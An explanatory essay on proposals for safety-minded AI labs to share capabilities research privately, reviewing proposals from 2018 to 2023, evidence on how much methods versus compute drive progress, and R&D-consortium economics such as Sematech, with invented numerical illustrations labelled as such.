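# Sharing AI capabilities research only among careful labs

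## What the proposal is and where it came from

Some researchers who worry about the dangers of advanced AI favour having labs with good safety records privately share methods for making AI systems more capable with each other, rather than publishing them or keeping them to themselves. They hope that careful labs would then reach dangerous levels of capability well before careless ones, and could use the time in between to make their systems safe.

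Publishing research and keeping it secret both have drawbacks. Suppose a lab discovers a training method that halves the cost of reaching a given level of performance. A careless developer can use the method the next month if the lab publishes it, but if the lab keeps it secret, another careful lab may spend half a year rediscovering it and may fall behind the careless developer in the meantime. Private sharing is meant to avoid both problems, and it works only as long as the recipients are careful and the method stays secret.

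*Capabilities research* is work that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to build. *Safety research* is work that makes them less likely to do harm, for instance by showing how a system reaches its outputs or by keeping it under human control. The *sharing group* is the set of labs that exchange capabilities research privately under agreed conditions. An *outside lab* is any developer not in the group, including a careful lab that declined to join.

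The *critical level* is the level of capability at which a badly controlled system could cause a catastrophe. Nobody knows where it is. The *lead* is the time between the first careful lab reaching that level and the first outside lab reaching it. To use invented numbers, if the first careful lab would get there in 30 months and the first outside lab in 33, the lead is three months. If private sharing speeds up the careful lab by four months and doesn't help the outside lab, the lead grows to seven months. But the careful lab then reaches the critical level in 26 months, so everyone else has four months less to prepare. If the outside lab also gains four months, the lead returns to three months, and everyone else still has four months less to prepare.

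### Findings that serve both capability and safety

The proposal is harder to judge because many findings are not plainly about capability or plainly about safety. Nate Soares (2018), in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, illustrated this with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic computes with lower and upper bounds instead of single numbers, which shows the user how large the rounding error can get. It doesn't speed anything up, so a safety technique like it could safely be shared with everyone. Probability theory can't sort cat photographs by itself either, but the inventors of machine learning relied on it heavily. A theory of safe AI that resembled probability theory might lead capabilities researchers to their next idea years later, and its discoverer would have trouble predicting that.

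*Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, posted in September 2022 by an independent researcher who writes as porby, gives a more direct example. In porby's hypothetical, someone studying how models behave on inputs unlike their training data accidentally finds a trick that makes a network generalise very quickly, and the resulting model does well on tests of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. The same trick lets a two-billion-parameter model, trained on one workstation, predict text better than a well-known OpenAI model of the day. Porby admits to exaggerating the case, but the underlying problem is real enough. A system that generalises reliably is both safer and more useful, so a method for building one will interest both safety and capabilities researchers.

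### The proposals, 2018 to 2023

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised selective sharing as a question for further research. Their report grew out of a workshop in Oxford and dealt with people who deliberately use AI to attack others. They suggested that developers might disclose especially hazardous capabilities, such as those useful for automated hacking, only to organisations that meet certain criteria. Recipients might need established security routines, or might have to accept random inspections by other members or by an agency they all trusted. The suggestion was modelled on information-sharing centres in cybersecurity, where companies tell one another about attacks. More people would examine a dangerous finding than any single lab could supply, and attackers would not get it. Members would publish the finding if they concluded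 that wider release was harmless.

Brundage and colleagues' version is a defence against misuse. They expressly left races between developers out of scope, so their version does not depend on any lab having a lead. They also left open what members would exchange (code, papers, informal notes) and how rival groups would come to trust each other. They warned that a lab can cite the danger of misuse when its real motive is commercial secrecy, a warning that applies to every later version too.

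The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of safe AI, changed its publication policy in November of the same year. Most results would now stay inside the institute unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares, writing for the institute, gave several reasons. Nobody could predict what a theoretical insight might lead to five or ten years later. Researchers who expected to publish avoided whole areas of thought in case the results proved dangerous, and they said they thought more freely at closed retreats. Half-formed theory was also of little use to outsiders, and writing it up took time.

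MIRI did not set up a sharing group, but it kept the option of sharing each finding with the public, other closed safety groups, or groups strongly committed to security and the common good. Soares expected the policy to make recruitment and funding harder and to reduce outside feedback and collaboration. Releasing a result late also leaves others less time to build on it and makes it more likely that someone else has already duplicated the work. The evidence that secrecy helped is the staff's own impression of how they think, which may be good evidence about a small institute doing abstract theory but is weak evidence about a commercial lab with products to ship.

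By 2022 the argument had moved from misuse to racing, the pressure on a developer to cut corners because somebody else may finish first. In a scenario from that year, a leading AI company expects that within a year it will be able to build transformative AI, meaning AI that can automate most of what people do to advance science and technology. It thinks it has six months to two years before anyone else could deploy something comparable. It may cause a catastrophe if it hurries, but a less careful developer may cause one if it waits too long. So the company works on making its systems safe, guards them against theft, seeks deals with other developers, and produces widely useful things such as safety techniques. Alongside it, a monitoring body, which could be anything from a private nonprofit to an agency backed by a treaty, tracks advanced projects, encourages good safety and information practices,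 and presses governments to stop projects that look dangerous.

In this scenario the company and the monitoring body decide case by case who learns what. Techniques for preventing loss of control can go to nearly everyone, since even a careless developer might use them to fix a flaw. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make a trained system work, should go to no one, because anyone who steals them has the system. Decisions are harder when the same information helps developers both avoid dangerous AI and build powerful AI. That material would go to labs likely to make a serious effort on safety, but would not be made public. Deals between companies could range from a limited exchange agreement to a merger. One purpose of these deals is to keep careful developers ahead of the rest, and sharing capabilities research would serve that purpose. The scenario generously assumes that the company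 and the monitoring body are both competent and well-meaning and that each believes this of the other. It also includes no test for which labs count as cautious.

A toy model is enough to make the argument for pooling capabilities research itself. Suppose a dangerously capable system requires ten key ideas, then months or years of engineering once a team has all ten. If everyone publishes, all teams start the engineering at about the same time, but if everyone keeps secrets, the most inventive team gets a head start, whether or not it is careful. Now suppose two careful labs pool their ideas. One has seven and the other has six, with four in common, so together they have nine. An outside lab with eight was ahead of each of them and is now behind both. The numbers are invented, and the weak assumption is that ideas keep their value. Outsiders reinvent them or find something newer that makes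 them obsolete, which ends the head start. This is one reason to expect a deep understanding of how learning works to be worth guarding for longer than this year's best training technique.

Some researchers outside the large labs had findings they were afraid to publish and nobody safe to tell. Porby proposed an online hub where anyone could easily submit material but few could read it, with stricter permissions for more sensitive items and contracts to enforce confidentiality. The hub was for safety work that touches on capability, and porby did not want it to become a store of the most dangerous secrets. According to a follow-up comment on *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, porby asked about a dozen people in the field about the idea. Most thought the hub might be useful if it caught on, but it did not solve a problem that any of them had, and nobody was keen to do the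 work of coordinating across the access levels. Porby also came to expect that staff of large organisations would submit only what they would have published anyway. A dozen informal replies is thin evidence, though they came from the people the hub was meant to serve.

A simpler version appeared in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money. One or more safety labs would open their internal documents and discussions to independent researchers who signed a confidentiality agreement, a promise not to compete and a restriction on publishing. These researchers would receive no salary and report to no one. The aim was to help safety researchers outside the leading labs, who risked studying outdated models or repeating work already done in secret as those labs stopped publishing. Capability findings would pass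 from labs to individual safety researchers, which differs from two competing developers helping each other build stronger systems.

The same question came up later in 2023 in interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside a trained model, because understanding models well enough might show people how to improve them. One suggestion was a network of researchers from different organisations who would share freely with each other and promise not to use what they learned to push the frontier of capability. The suggestion came with two reservations: closing the field would slow its growth, and the field was probably not yet close to insights that would matter much for capability. Members of a sharing group in the full sense would instead use what they learned to get ahead.

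In *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023) drew on how biology, cybersecurity and nuclear research handle dangerous knowledge to propose procedures for AI labs. A review board with members from a lab's technical safety, governance and security teams would advise on whether to publish a finding, withhold it or remove the sensitive parts. One company, Conjecture, already sorted its findings into secret, private and public. Before any major release, researchers would fill in a questionnaire about its effect on race dynamics and on incautious developers. If a finding had both good and bad uses, they would by default write the paper, time-stamp it, store it in an encrypted repository, and publish it only after another team had published something similar or a set period had passed. Robert Hooke similarly announced his law of springs as an anagram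 to secure credit without revealing the discovery.

This last procedure does concern capabilities research. Wasil and colleagues had in mind *algorithmic insights*, meaning techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems. Their examples were new architectures and the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result on how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. They argued that public release favours the least careful developers. Even if nine in ten are cautious, the tenth may be the one most willing to scale up and deploy. They recommended delaying the release of such insights, and mentioned exchange between labs only in their list of topics for future research. The exchange they described there was of warnings, in which a lab that discovers its model has a dangerous ability or a tendency to misbehave tells a vetted group of others so that they can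 slow down or look for a fix together.

Few of these proposals would have rival labs trade methods for building stronger AI. MIRI, porby's hub and the interpretability network all start from safety work and restrict it because it might reveal ways to advance capabilities. Brundage and colleagues start from dangerous capabilities, but in order to find defences. Only the 2022 racing scenario and the pooling argument give careful developers a reason to help each other advance. The difference is clearest when research leaks, because a safety technique with some capability value may at least make the outside lab safer, while a cheaper training method only makes it faster.

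### Open publication, safety-only exchange and a single project

Open publication was long the normal practice in AI. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) examined how it would affect the arrival of very advanced systems. Bostrom thought openness was mostly beneficial in the short run, because useful techniques spread quickly and cheaply, but he worried that it would make the end of the race to build such systems closer. When every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, so more of them are near the front. If the controls on a new system take six months after everything else is finished, a developer who stops to add them in a tight race may lose the lead to someone less careful. A developer whose safe system runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one may lose it too. The more developers there are near the front,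 the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom also gave weight to the arguments for openness. Openness makes it harder for a small group to monopolise the benefits of AI. It lets outside experts examine a system whose builders may have convinced themselves it is safe. Developers also have less reason to hurry if they expect to share in the benefits whoever wins. And if the critical level is far off, early openness does little harm, because whatever a lab publishes today would have spread by then anyway. But for someone whose main aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction or permanent ruin, he thought losing the option to pause was an important argument against openness about algorithms and code.

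This argument supports only half of the proposal. Withholding research from outside labs preserves the gap that a pause requires, but sharing it inside the group narrows the gaps between members, so each has closer rivals than before. On Bostrom's reasoning, the members would gain room to pause only if they could count on one another to pause too. He did favour arrangements that might help with this, including joint research ventures, pledges of collaboration and developers holding stock in each other, because a company that profits from a rival's success has less reason to cut corners to beat it.

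Sharing only safety findings is much less risky. Bostrom considered openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" so long as it does not reveal too much about other things, and large developers already exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Such an exchange does not lengthen the careful labs' lead by speeding them up, but it may make each month of a lead more productive. It may also make a careless lab's systems somewhat safer if that lab adopts the techniques. The exchange has no good way to handle findings that advance both safety and capabilities. Its members must either leave them out or treat them as capabilities research.

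At the far end is a merger of all advanced work into one project. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international institution that would be the only body in the world with permission to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power, make cloud providers enforce the ban, and control the supply of specialised chips. If the ban held, there would be no outside lab to stay ahead of, and the consortium could stop work for as long as it lacked proof that its next system was safe. A sharing group gets no such freedom. Its members remain separate companies with their own models and customers, outside labs carry on as before, and any pause must fit inside the lead. (OpenAI's pledge to stop competing with a safety-minded rival that comes close first, and to help it, falls somewhere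 in between.)

Two companies could start a sharing group next month, if the law allows it, whereas MAGIC needs a treaty and a worldwide system of enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues did not address whether these are politically feasible. They allowed that the consortium might be fewer than ten coordinated labs, each setting its own scientific direction, which would look much like a sharing group with a legal monopoly. They also wanted the consortium to vet its research before passing anything on, even to scientists from member states. Their example was a method for getting the same ability out of a smaller and more controllable model, which could make the largest existing models much more powerful if applied to them.

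## What could be shared and how much it is worth

Labs build AI systems from computing power, data and methods. A sharing group would mainly exchange methods, because a lab can give a method away and still have it. The exchange is worth most when a method greatly improves systems and the other members have nothing like it. It is worth little to a lab that cannot use the method.

### Training, post-training and inference methods

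*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts algorithmic insights by the stage at which a developer uses them.

Training insights improve a model before or during its main training. The mixture-of-experts design, for example, splits a network into many specialised parts and sends each piece of text through only a few of them. The model can then be much larger without more calculation for each word. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI built its Kimi K3 model with 896 such parts and uses 16 of them for any one request, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*.

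Post-training insights help developers improve a model after its main training. For example, in reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly. A lab that had obtained this technique before its inventors published it could have made every language model it trained from then on far easier to use, though it would still have had to train those models itself.

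Inference insights make a finished model cheaper to run or improve its answers while it runs. As a chatbot writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for all the earlier words in the chip's memory. If the software allocates that memory in small pages as the answer grows, instead of reserving a large block in advance, the same chip can serve more users. A lab that uses AI agents in its own research can also run more of them.

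Someone who cannot train a large model has little use for a new training method. But many post-training and inference methods cost little to use, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that a small team could use them to strengthen a model that is already public. These methods would be the easiest to adopt, both for members of a sharing group and for a careless outsider who obtained them.

Their definition leaves out model weights, raw datasets, computing power and textbook knowledge. A method for cleaning data counts as an insight, but the cleaned data does not. Weights are useful immediately, while a method can improve several generations of models. Leaving out data may be the bigger problem, because a lab that received only a method would still have to find the data to use with it. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about language models, leading American labs pay enormous sums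 for new datasets and training environments, which are simulated tasks where a model practises and receives a score. Labs close behind them buy these later at a steep discount.

### Why a recipe needs chips and engineers

The Chinese developer DeepSeek, which people often cite as proof that clever methods can replace chips, had a great many chips when it developed its methods. Its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests after training with roughly a tenth as much computing power. DeepSeek reported spending 5.6 million dollars on computing for V3's final training run, but that figure left out all the earlier research and experiments. Analysts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite put the company's total spending on servers at about 1.6 billion dollars.

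Even a finished model may be useless to someone without the hardware to run it. Anyone can download Kimi K3's weights, but they take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended set-up for running the model uses 64 or more specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Chips also limit how fast a lab can test ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, used a simple model in which progress in methods is proportional to

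$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{research compute})^{0.45}$$

where research compute is the computing power that a lab spends on experiments. Doubling the labour alone speeds up progress by a factor of 1.46, and doubling both inputs doubles it. The exponents are assumptions, but the general point is hard to dispute: researchers without chips cannot find out which of their ideas work.

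A good record of failed experiments could be worth more to a rival lab than the latest promising idea. A lab that receives an untested idea must still run the experiments. Receiving the results too, including the failures and the scale of each test, saves it computing power as well as labour.

### Effective compute and the value of a swap

*Effective compute* is the computing power used in training, multiplied by the gain from better methods. If a new method lets a lab reach the same performance with half the computing power, the lab's effective compute has doubled without any new chips.

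Suppose two labs have equal chips. Lab A has a method that multiplies its effective compute by 2, and lab B has a different one that multiplies it by 1.5. If the methods work independently, a lab using both has 2 × 1.5 = 3 times the effective compute that its chips alone would give. A swap therefore takes A from 2 to 3, a gain of 1.5 times, and B from 1.5 to 3, a gain of 2 times. Each lab gains the other's factor, so the lab that was behind gains more.

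The product of 3 is an upper bound if the methods overlap. For example, A's method might save computing power by skipping uninformative text, and B's might do the same less thoroughly. B's would then save little more once A's was in place.

| Overlap between the methods | Combined factor | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 1.5 times | 2.0 times |
| Partial | 2.4 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
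| Complete | 2.0 | none | 1.33 times |

With complete overlap A gives away its advantage and gets nothing back. Neither lab can be sure of the overlap before it has seen the other's method, by which time it is too late to refuse. (Two methods can also reinforce each other and give more than the product, but a lab would be unwise to count on it.)

The numbers are invented but plausible. Moonshot said two design changes made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning computing power and data into ability.

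Growth rates from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues can be used to convert a factor of improvement into time. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a roughly threefold gain each year. The computing power used to train leading models grew about fivefold a year, so their effective compute grew about fifteenfold a year. At that pace, a factor of 2 is worth about three months of progress, and a factor of 1.5 a little under two. For a lab that cannot get more chips and improves only through better methods, a factor of 2 is worth between seven and eight months. A given method therefore saves more time for a lab that is short of chips, which is a disadvantage for the sharing group if the method leaks to such a lab.

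### What 809 models show about methods and computing power

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much of the difference between models comes from computing power and how much from methods. The three MIT researchers gathered data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each they had the training compute, often an estimate, and the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects. They then fitted this equation:

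$$\ln\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10}(c_i) + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the score of model $i$, as a fraction and corrected for guessing, and $c_i$ is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer, used because a model scoring 95 percent has little room to improve. The term $\delta_t$ is what the whole field gained by period $t$, and $\nu_j$ is how much more developer $j$ gets out of the same compute than small developers do. The constant is $\beta_0$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is whatever remains particular to model $i$.

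The estimate of $\beta_c$ was 0.789, so ten times as much compute would lift a model from a score of 50 percent to about 69 percent. Dividing any of the other terms by $\beta_c$ and raising 10 to the result converts it to a compute factor. For the last period, which began in July 2024, $\delta_t$ was 0.692, and $10^{0.692/0.789}$ is about 7.5. A developer in the first period, which ended in September 2023, would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar model from the last period. Mertens and colleagues call this shared algorithmic progress.

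The differences between developers were larger still. DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and Microsoft about 61 times as efficiently. The largest advantages tended to be among developers of smaller models. Among models from the same developer, one at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th, after adjusting for release date.

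At the frontier, though, compute mattered far more than anything else. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6 percent. Training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between them. In the equation, compute accounted for 77 percent of the earlier model's performance and 88 percent of the later one's, which Mertens and colleagues round to between 80 and 90 percent. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5. Compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developers' own methods 0.3, while GPT-4.5's inefficiency by OpenAI's own standards subtracted 1.3.

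Methods mattered far more for reducing the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold over the period, and shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell nearly 8,000-fold.

A sharing group with worse access to chips would be unlikely to stay ahead through better methods. Methods still matter between leading rivals, though. Even if compute explains most of the growth over two years, it doesn't explain any difference between two labs that have the same amount of it, and a factor of 2 from better methods may decide which of them is first.

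The finding about fixed levels is more worrying for the proposal, because the critical level is a fixed level of capability. The first lab will probably need enormous computing power to reach it. Others can then reach it with fewer chips as methods improve, so secrecy about methods may matter more for slowing followers than for speeding up the leader.

The developer term is an imperfect guide to what a swap would be worth. It includes good datasets, engineering skill and the use of stronger models as teachers, much of which a lab could not pass on by sharing a recipe. It also measures a lab's overall efficiency without identifying its methods, so two equally efficient labs might know the same methods, or completely different ones and have a great deal to teach each other. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the estimates are too imprecise to rule out that these labs are no more efficient than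 small developers.

Developers of large closed models rarely publish their training compute, so Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates for 16 models. When they excluded these, compute was still the dominant factor among the leading models. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and were among the biggest advances of the period. The gain from shared progress was 11-fold on a second test, of difficult mathematics, compared with 7.5-fold on the first. The estimates place the whole 7.5-fold gain before the middle of 2024, so it would be rash to infer a steady yearly rate from it.

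The data also end in March 2025, and progress has since sped up. The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems helping with the research. Tadepalli argued that AI's share falls below half if Anthropic also expanded its computing power for experiments, which it had good reason to do. Either way, better methods probably explain more of the recent progress at the frontier than they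 did in the MIT data.

Figures from OpenAI point in the same direction less clearly, because they don't separate the effect of better methods from that of chips. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave the log-perplexity of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this figure had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. The measure can still help labs compare themselves. thezvi reported in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Microsoft tested its own base model on OpenAI's private test text and scored 0.819, close to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Members of a sharing group could use a similar common test to see whether swapping research had helped.

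### Whether better methods favour labs with less compute

If two labs adopt the same improvement and benefit equally, a tenfold gap in computing power between them stays tenfold. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, starts from this observation and considers three ways that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute might make up the difference.

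Such a lab could invent better methods faster than the leaders, because scarcity pushes it to be efficient and it can try riskier designs when a failed training run costs it less. But the leaders can pay for more experiments and more of the best researchers. Some inventions also bring larger gains as training compute grows. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, is one of them. A twofold gain measured in a small experiment may therefore be larger or smaller at full scale, and two members of a sharing group may get different value from the same method if they have unequal computing power.

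A lab that is behind could also copy the leaders' methods. Academics came fairly close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and with little public information. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. But the leaders can copy other labs too, and a lab that learns a method may need another three months to train a model with it. Epoch AI doubted that copying could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute.

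Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, looked more promising. Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that it lets a lab get several times more out of its compute, but not enough to close a tenfold gap. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into one with 32 billion parameters, the smaller model scored 94.3 percent on a mathematics test, against 97.3 percent for R1. It fell further behind on hard science questions, scoring 62.1 percent against 71.5. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 33.8 percent on the science test.

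Distillation requires access to a strong model, but not to the research behind it. An outside lab might therefore gain from the sharing group's work even if every method stayed secret, because the members sell access to better models. The group could prevent some of this by keeping its best models to itself, but it would lose considerable revenue.

### What insiders know and how far followers trail

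Chips account for some of the leaders' advantage, and secret methods account for some of the rest. In *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, written for Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, Buck and Anders assessed the secret methods by considering what employees know. Buck's median guess was that an employee's private knowledge is worth about as much to a well-connected outside researcher as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and the employees he asked gave similar answers. He considered algorithms and network designs the least important part of that knowledge.

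The estimated value of the labs' secrets is low, but it is their value to someone trying to make AI go well. A safety researcher might learn nothing from a training trick that halves the compute a rival lab needs. The estimate also rests on one person's judgement and some informal conversations.

Their examples are more useful for judging a swap. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, so sharing them among the three labs would have been worth nothing. By contrast, OpenAI kept its work on reasoning models secret for about ten months before releasing the o1 model in September 2024, and Buck had heard that the company wrongly assumed its rivals already knew. Sharing that work early in that period might have saved another lab many months. Probably most findings would be worth little to the other members and an occasional one would be worth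 a great deal.

Anthropic evidently thinks its current methods are valuable. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that explaining what drives the speed-up was commercially sensitive and might also give others a roadmap for going faster. Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in saying this, but if it is right, the withheld material would be among the most useful things it could give to a careful rival.

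The gap between leading and following models gives a sense of scale for these estimates. Researchers usually measure it with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each one's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier.

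Other estimates are mostly a little higher. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Estimates also depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot prepare for.

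These figures probably understate how far behind the followers' methods are. Leading labs may reach a score in private long before they release a model. Distillation also raises a follower's scores without improving its research, as Buck and Anders noted. On the other hand, an outside lab could be a closed company rather than an open-weight developer, with as many chips as any member of the sharing group and no gap to close.

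A four-month gap is a factor of about 2.5 in effective compute at the fifteenfold yearly growth used earlier. A single leaked method worth a factor of 2 could close most of that gap if the follower had the chips and staff to use it. But chips and staff don't guarantee that a lab will keep up. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of data centres, yet in Raschka's comparison its Ergo model, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, nearly twice as far as Moonshot's model.

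## How a private exchange could make the outcome safer

If two careful labs have methods worth swapping, the swap makes the world safer only through a series of steps. The labs stop duplicating each other's work and so move faster. Their lead over the outside lab grows, and they use the extra months for testing and safety work. The first systems to reach the critical level are then safer than they would otherwise have been. There is some evidence from other industries that sharing cuts duplication, but very little that companies would use a lead to be more careful, which makes that the weakest step.

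### Less duplicated work

Sharing saves work only if both labs would otherwise have done it. If each is about to spend six months on the same problem, one can solve it and the other can use the answer. The second lab then has staff and chips to spare. It makes faster progress if it puts them into other capabilities research, but it could cut its budget instead.

Economists have studied what rival firms do in this position. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, modelled two firms that first choose how much research to do and then compete on sales. Research makes production cheaper. Firm $i$ can make each unit of its product for

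$$A - x_i - \beta x_j$$

where $A$ is the cost without any research, $x_i$ is the firm's own research and $x_j$ is its rival's. The knowledge spillover $\beta$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the benefit of one firm's research that reaches the other without payment. Research costs a firm $\gamma x_i^2/2$, so each further unit costs more than the last. The price is $a - bQ$, where $Q$ is the total output of both firms. Given the research that both have done, each firm produces

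$$q_i = \frac{(a-A) + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j}{3b}$$

The last term is the effect of the rival's research. If $\beta$ is above 0.5, that research lowers this firm's costs enough to raise its sales. If $\beta$ is below 0.5, the research mostly makes the rival a tougher competitor. A firm that sets its research budget alone ignores what its research does to the other firm's profits, but two firms that set their budgets together take it into account. They therefore do more research than separate firms when $\beta$ is above 0.5, and less when it is below:

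$$x_{\text{separate}} = \frac{(a-A)(2-\beta)}{4.5b\gamma-(2-\beta)(1+\beta)} \qquad x_{\text{joint}} = \frac{(a-A)(1+\beta)}{4.5b\gamma-(1+\beta)^2}$$

An agreement to share results also raises $\beta$ itself. In a correction to the article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) noted that spillovers are higher among members of an agreement than among other firms, and that $\beta = 1$ would mean perfect communication, for example through integrated laboratories. With the invented values $a = 20$, $A = 10$, $b = 1$ and $\gamma = 2$, the formulas give:

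| Arrangement | $\beta$ | Research by each firm | Fall in unit cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing, separate budgets | 0.2 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Full sharing, separate budgets | 1 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Full sharing, joint budgets | 1 | 4.0 | 8.0 |

Firms that share everything but keep separate budgets cut costs slightly less than firms that share almost nothing. Each gets the other's results for free and knows that its own results will help a competitor just as much, so both spend less on research. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, reached the same conclusion about joint ventures whose members decide separately how much research to do. Ventures whose members decided together gave consumers and firms the largest combined gain in most of the cases the paper covers.

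So a group that shares methods but lets each member set its own research budget may gain less speed than its founders expect. But the outside lab would give members a strong reason to keep spending. The 1988 model has no outside firm, and Flamm and Wang pointed out in *SEMATECH Revisited* that the theoretical literature generally assumes everyone joins.

### What happened at Sematech

Fourteen American chip makers formed the research consortium Sematech in 1987, when Japanese producers were taking their market. The US government paid roughly half of Sematech's budget of about 200 million dollars a year. Members contributed 1 percent of their chip sales, up to 15 million dollars each. They also lent it more than half of its 400 technical staff, for 6 to 30 months. Several executives later said that the technology spread most easily when people met in person, which suggests that AI labs would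 have to exchange staff as well as documents.

Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, tested two ideas about what the consortium did. Members' total research spending should have risen if they had joined to fund research that would benefit everyone but that nobody would pay for alone, and fallen if they had joined to avoid duplicating each other's work. Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at 71 firms, six of them members, between 1970 and 1993. They adjusted for each firm's usual level, its age, its spending the year before and conditions in the industry that year. Membership lowered the share by between 1 and 1.8 percentage points, a reduction of about 300 million dollars a year, or 9 percent of the industry's research spending. This is consistent with members having joined to avoid duplicating work.

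The finding is less reliable than it looks. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published numbers. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making or designing chips. After Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and five more years of data, the estimates were still very uncertain, but on balance they pointed to somewhat lower spending by members.

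Flamm and Wang also denied that lower spending would prove that sharing had caused it. In the 1988 model, firms that coordinate their budgets without sharing research also cut research when knowledge spillovers are small. Spillovers may well have been small in this industry. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *Sematech*, estimated that most knowledge about chip production stays inside the firm that gains it, although a significant fraction reaches others. Perhaps the best evidence that members got something useful is that many kept paying after the government subsidy ended in 1996.

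What the members did with the savings matters more for a sharing group, and there is no good evidence that they used them to move faster. Irwin and Klenow considered their productivity results uninformative because the figures for individual firms fluctuated too much. But they estimated that membership raised profits by 5 to 7 percent of sales relative to non-members, so the members may have kept the money. AI labs in a race would probably use spare chips for more experiments, but they could instead move spare staff and chips to safety research, which would make their systems safer without bringing the critical level any closer.

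The analogy with AI fails because faster progress in AI may not be good. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin measured welfare as consumer benefits plus firms' profits. By that measure, the ideal amount of research is larger than the amount done under any arrangement they compared, because their model doesn't include any danger from better products. Irwin and Klenow likewise counted it as efficient when firms acquired the same knowledge for less. If Sematech had brought better chips to market a year early, it would have been considered a success. A sharing group that brings the critical level of AI a year closer has taken a risk, and its defenders have to show that it got enough in return.

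### From speed to lead

In an illustrative case, two careful labs are 24 months from the critical level and an outside lab is 30 months from it, so the careful labs lead by 6 months. If sharing makes the careful labs 1.2 times as fast, they need only 24 / 1.2 = 20 months.

| | Without sharing | With sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Careful labs reach the critical level | month 24 | month 20 |
| Outside lab reaches it | month 30 | month 30 |
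| Lead | 6 months | 10 months |

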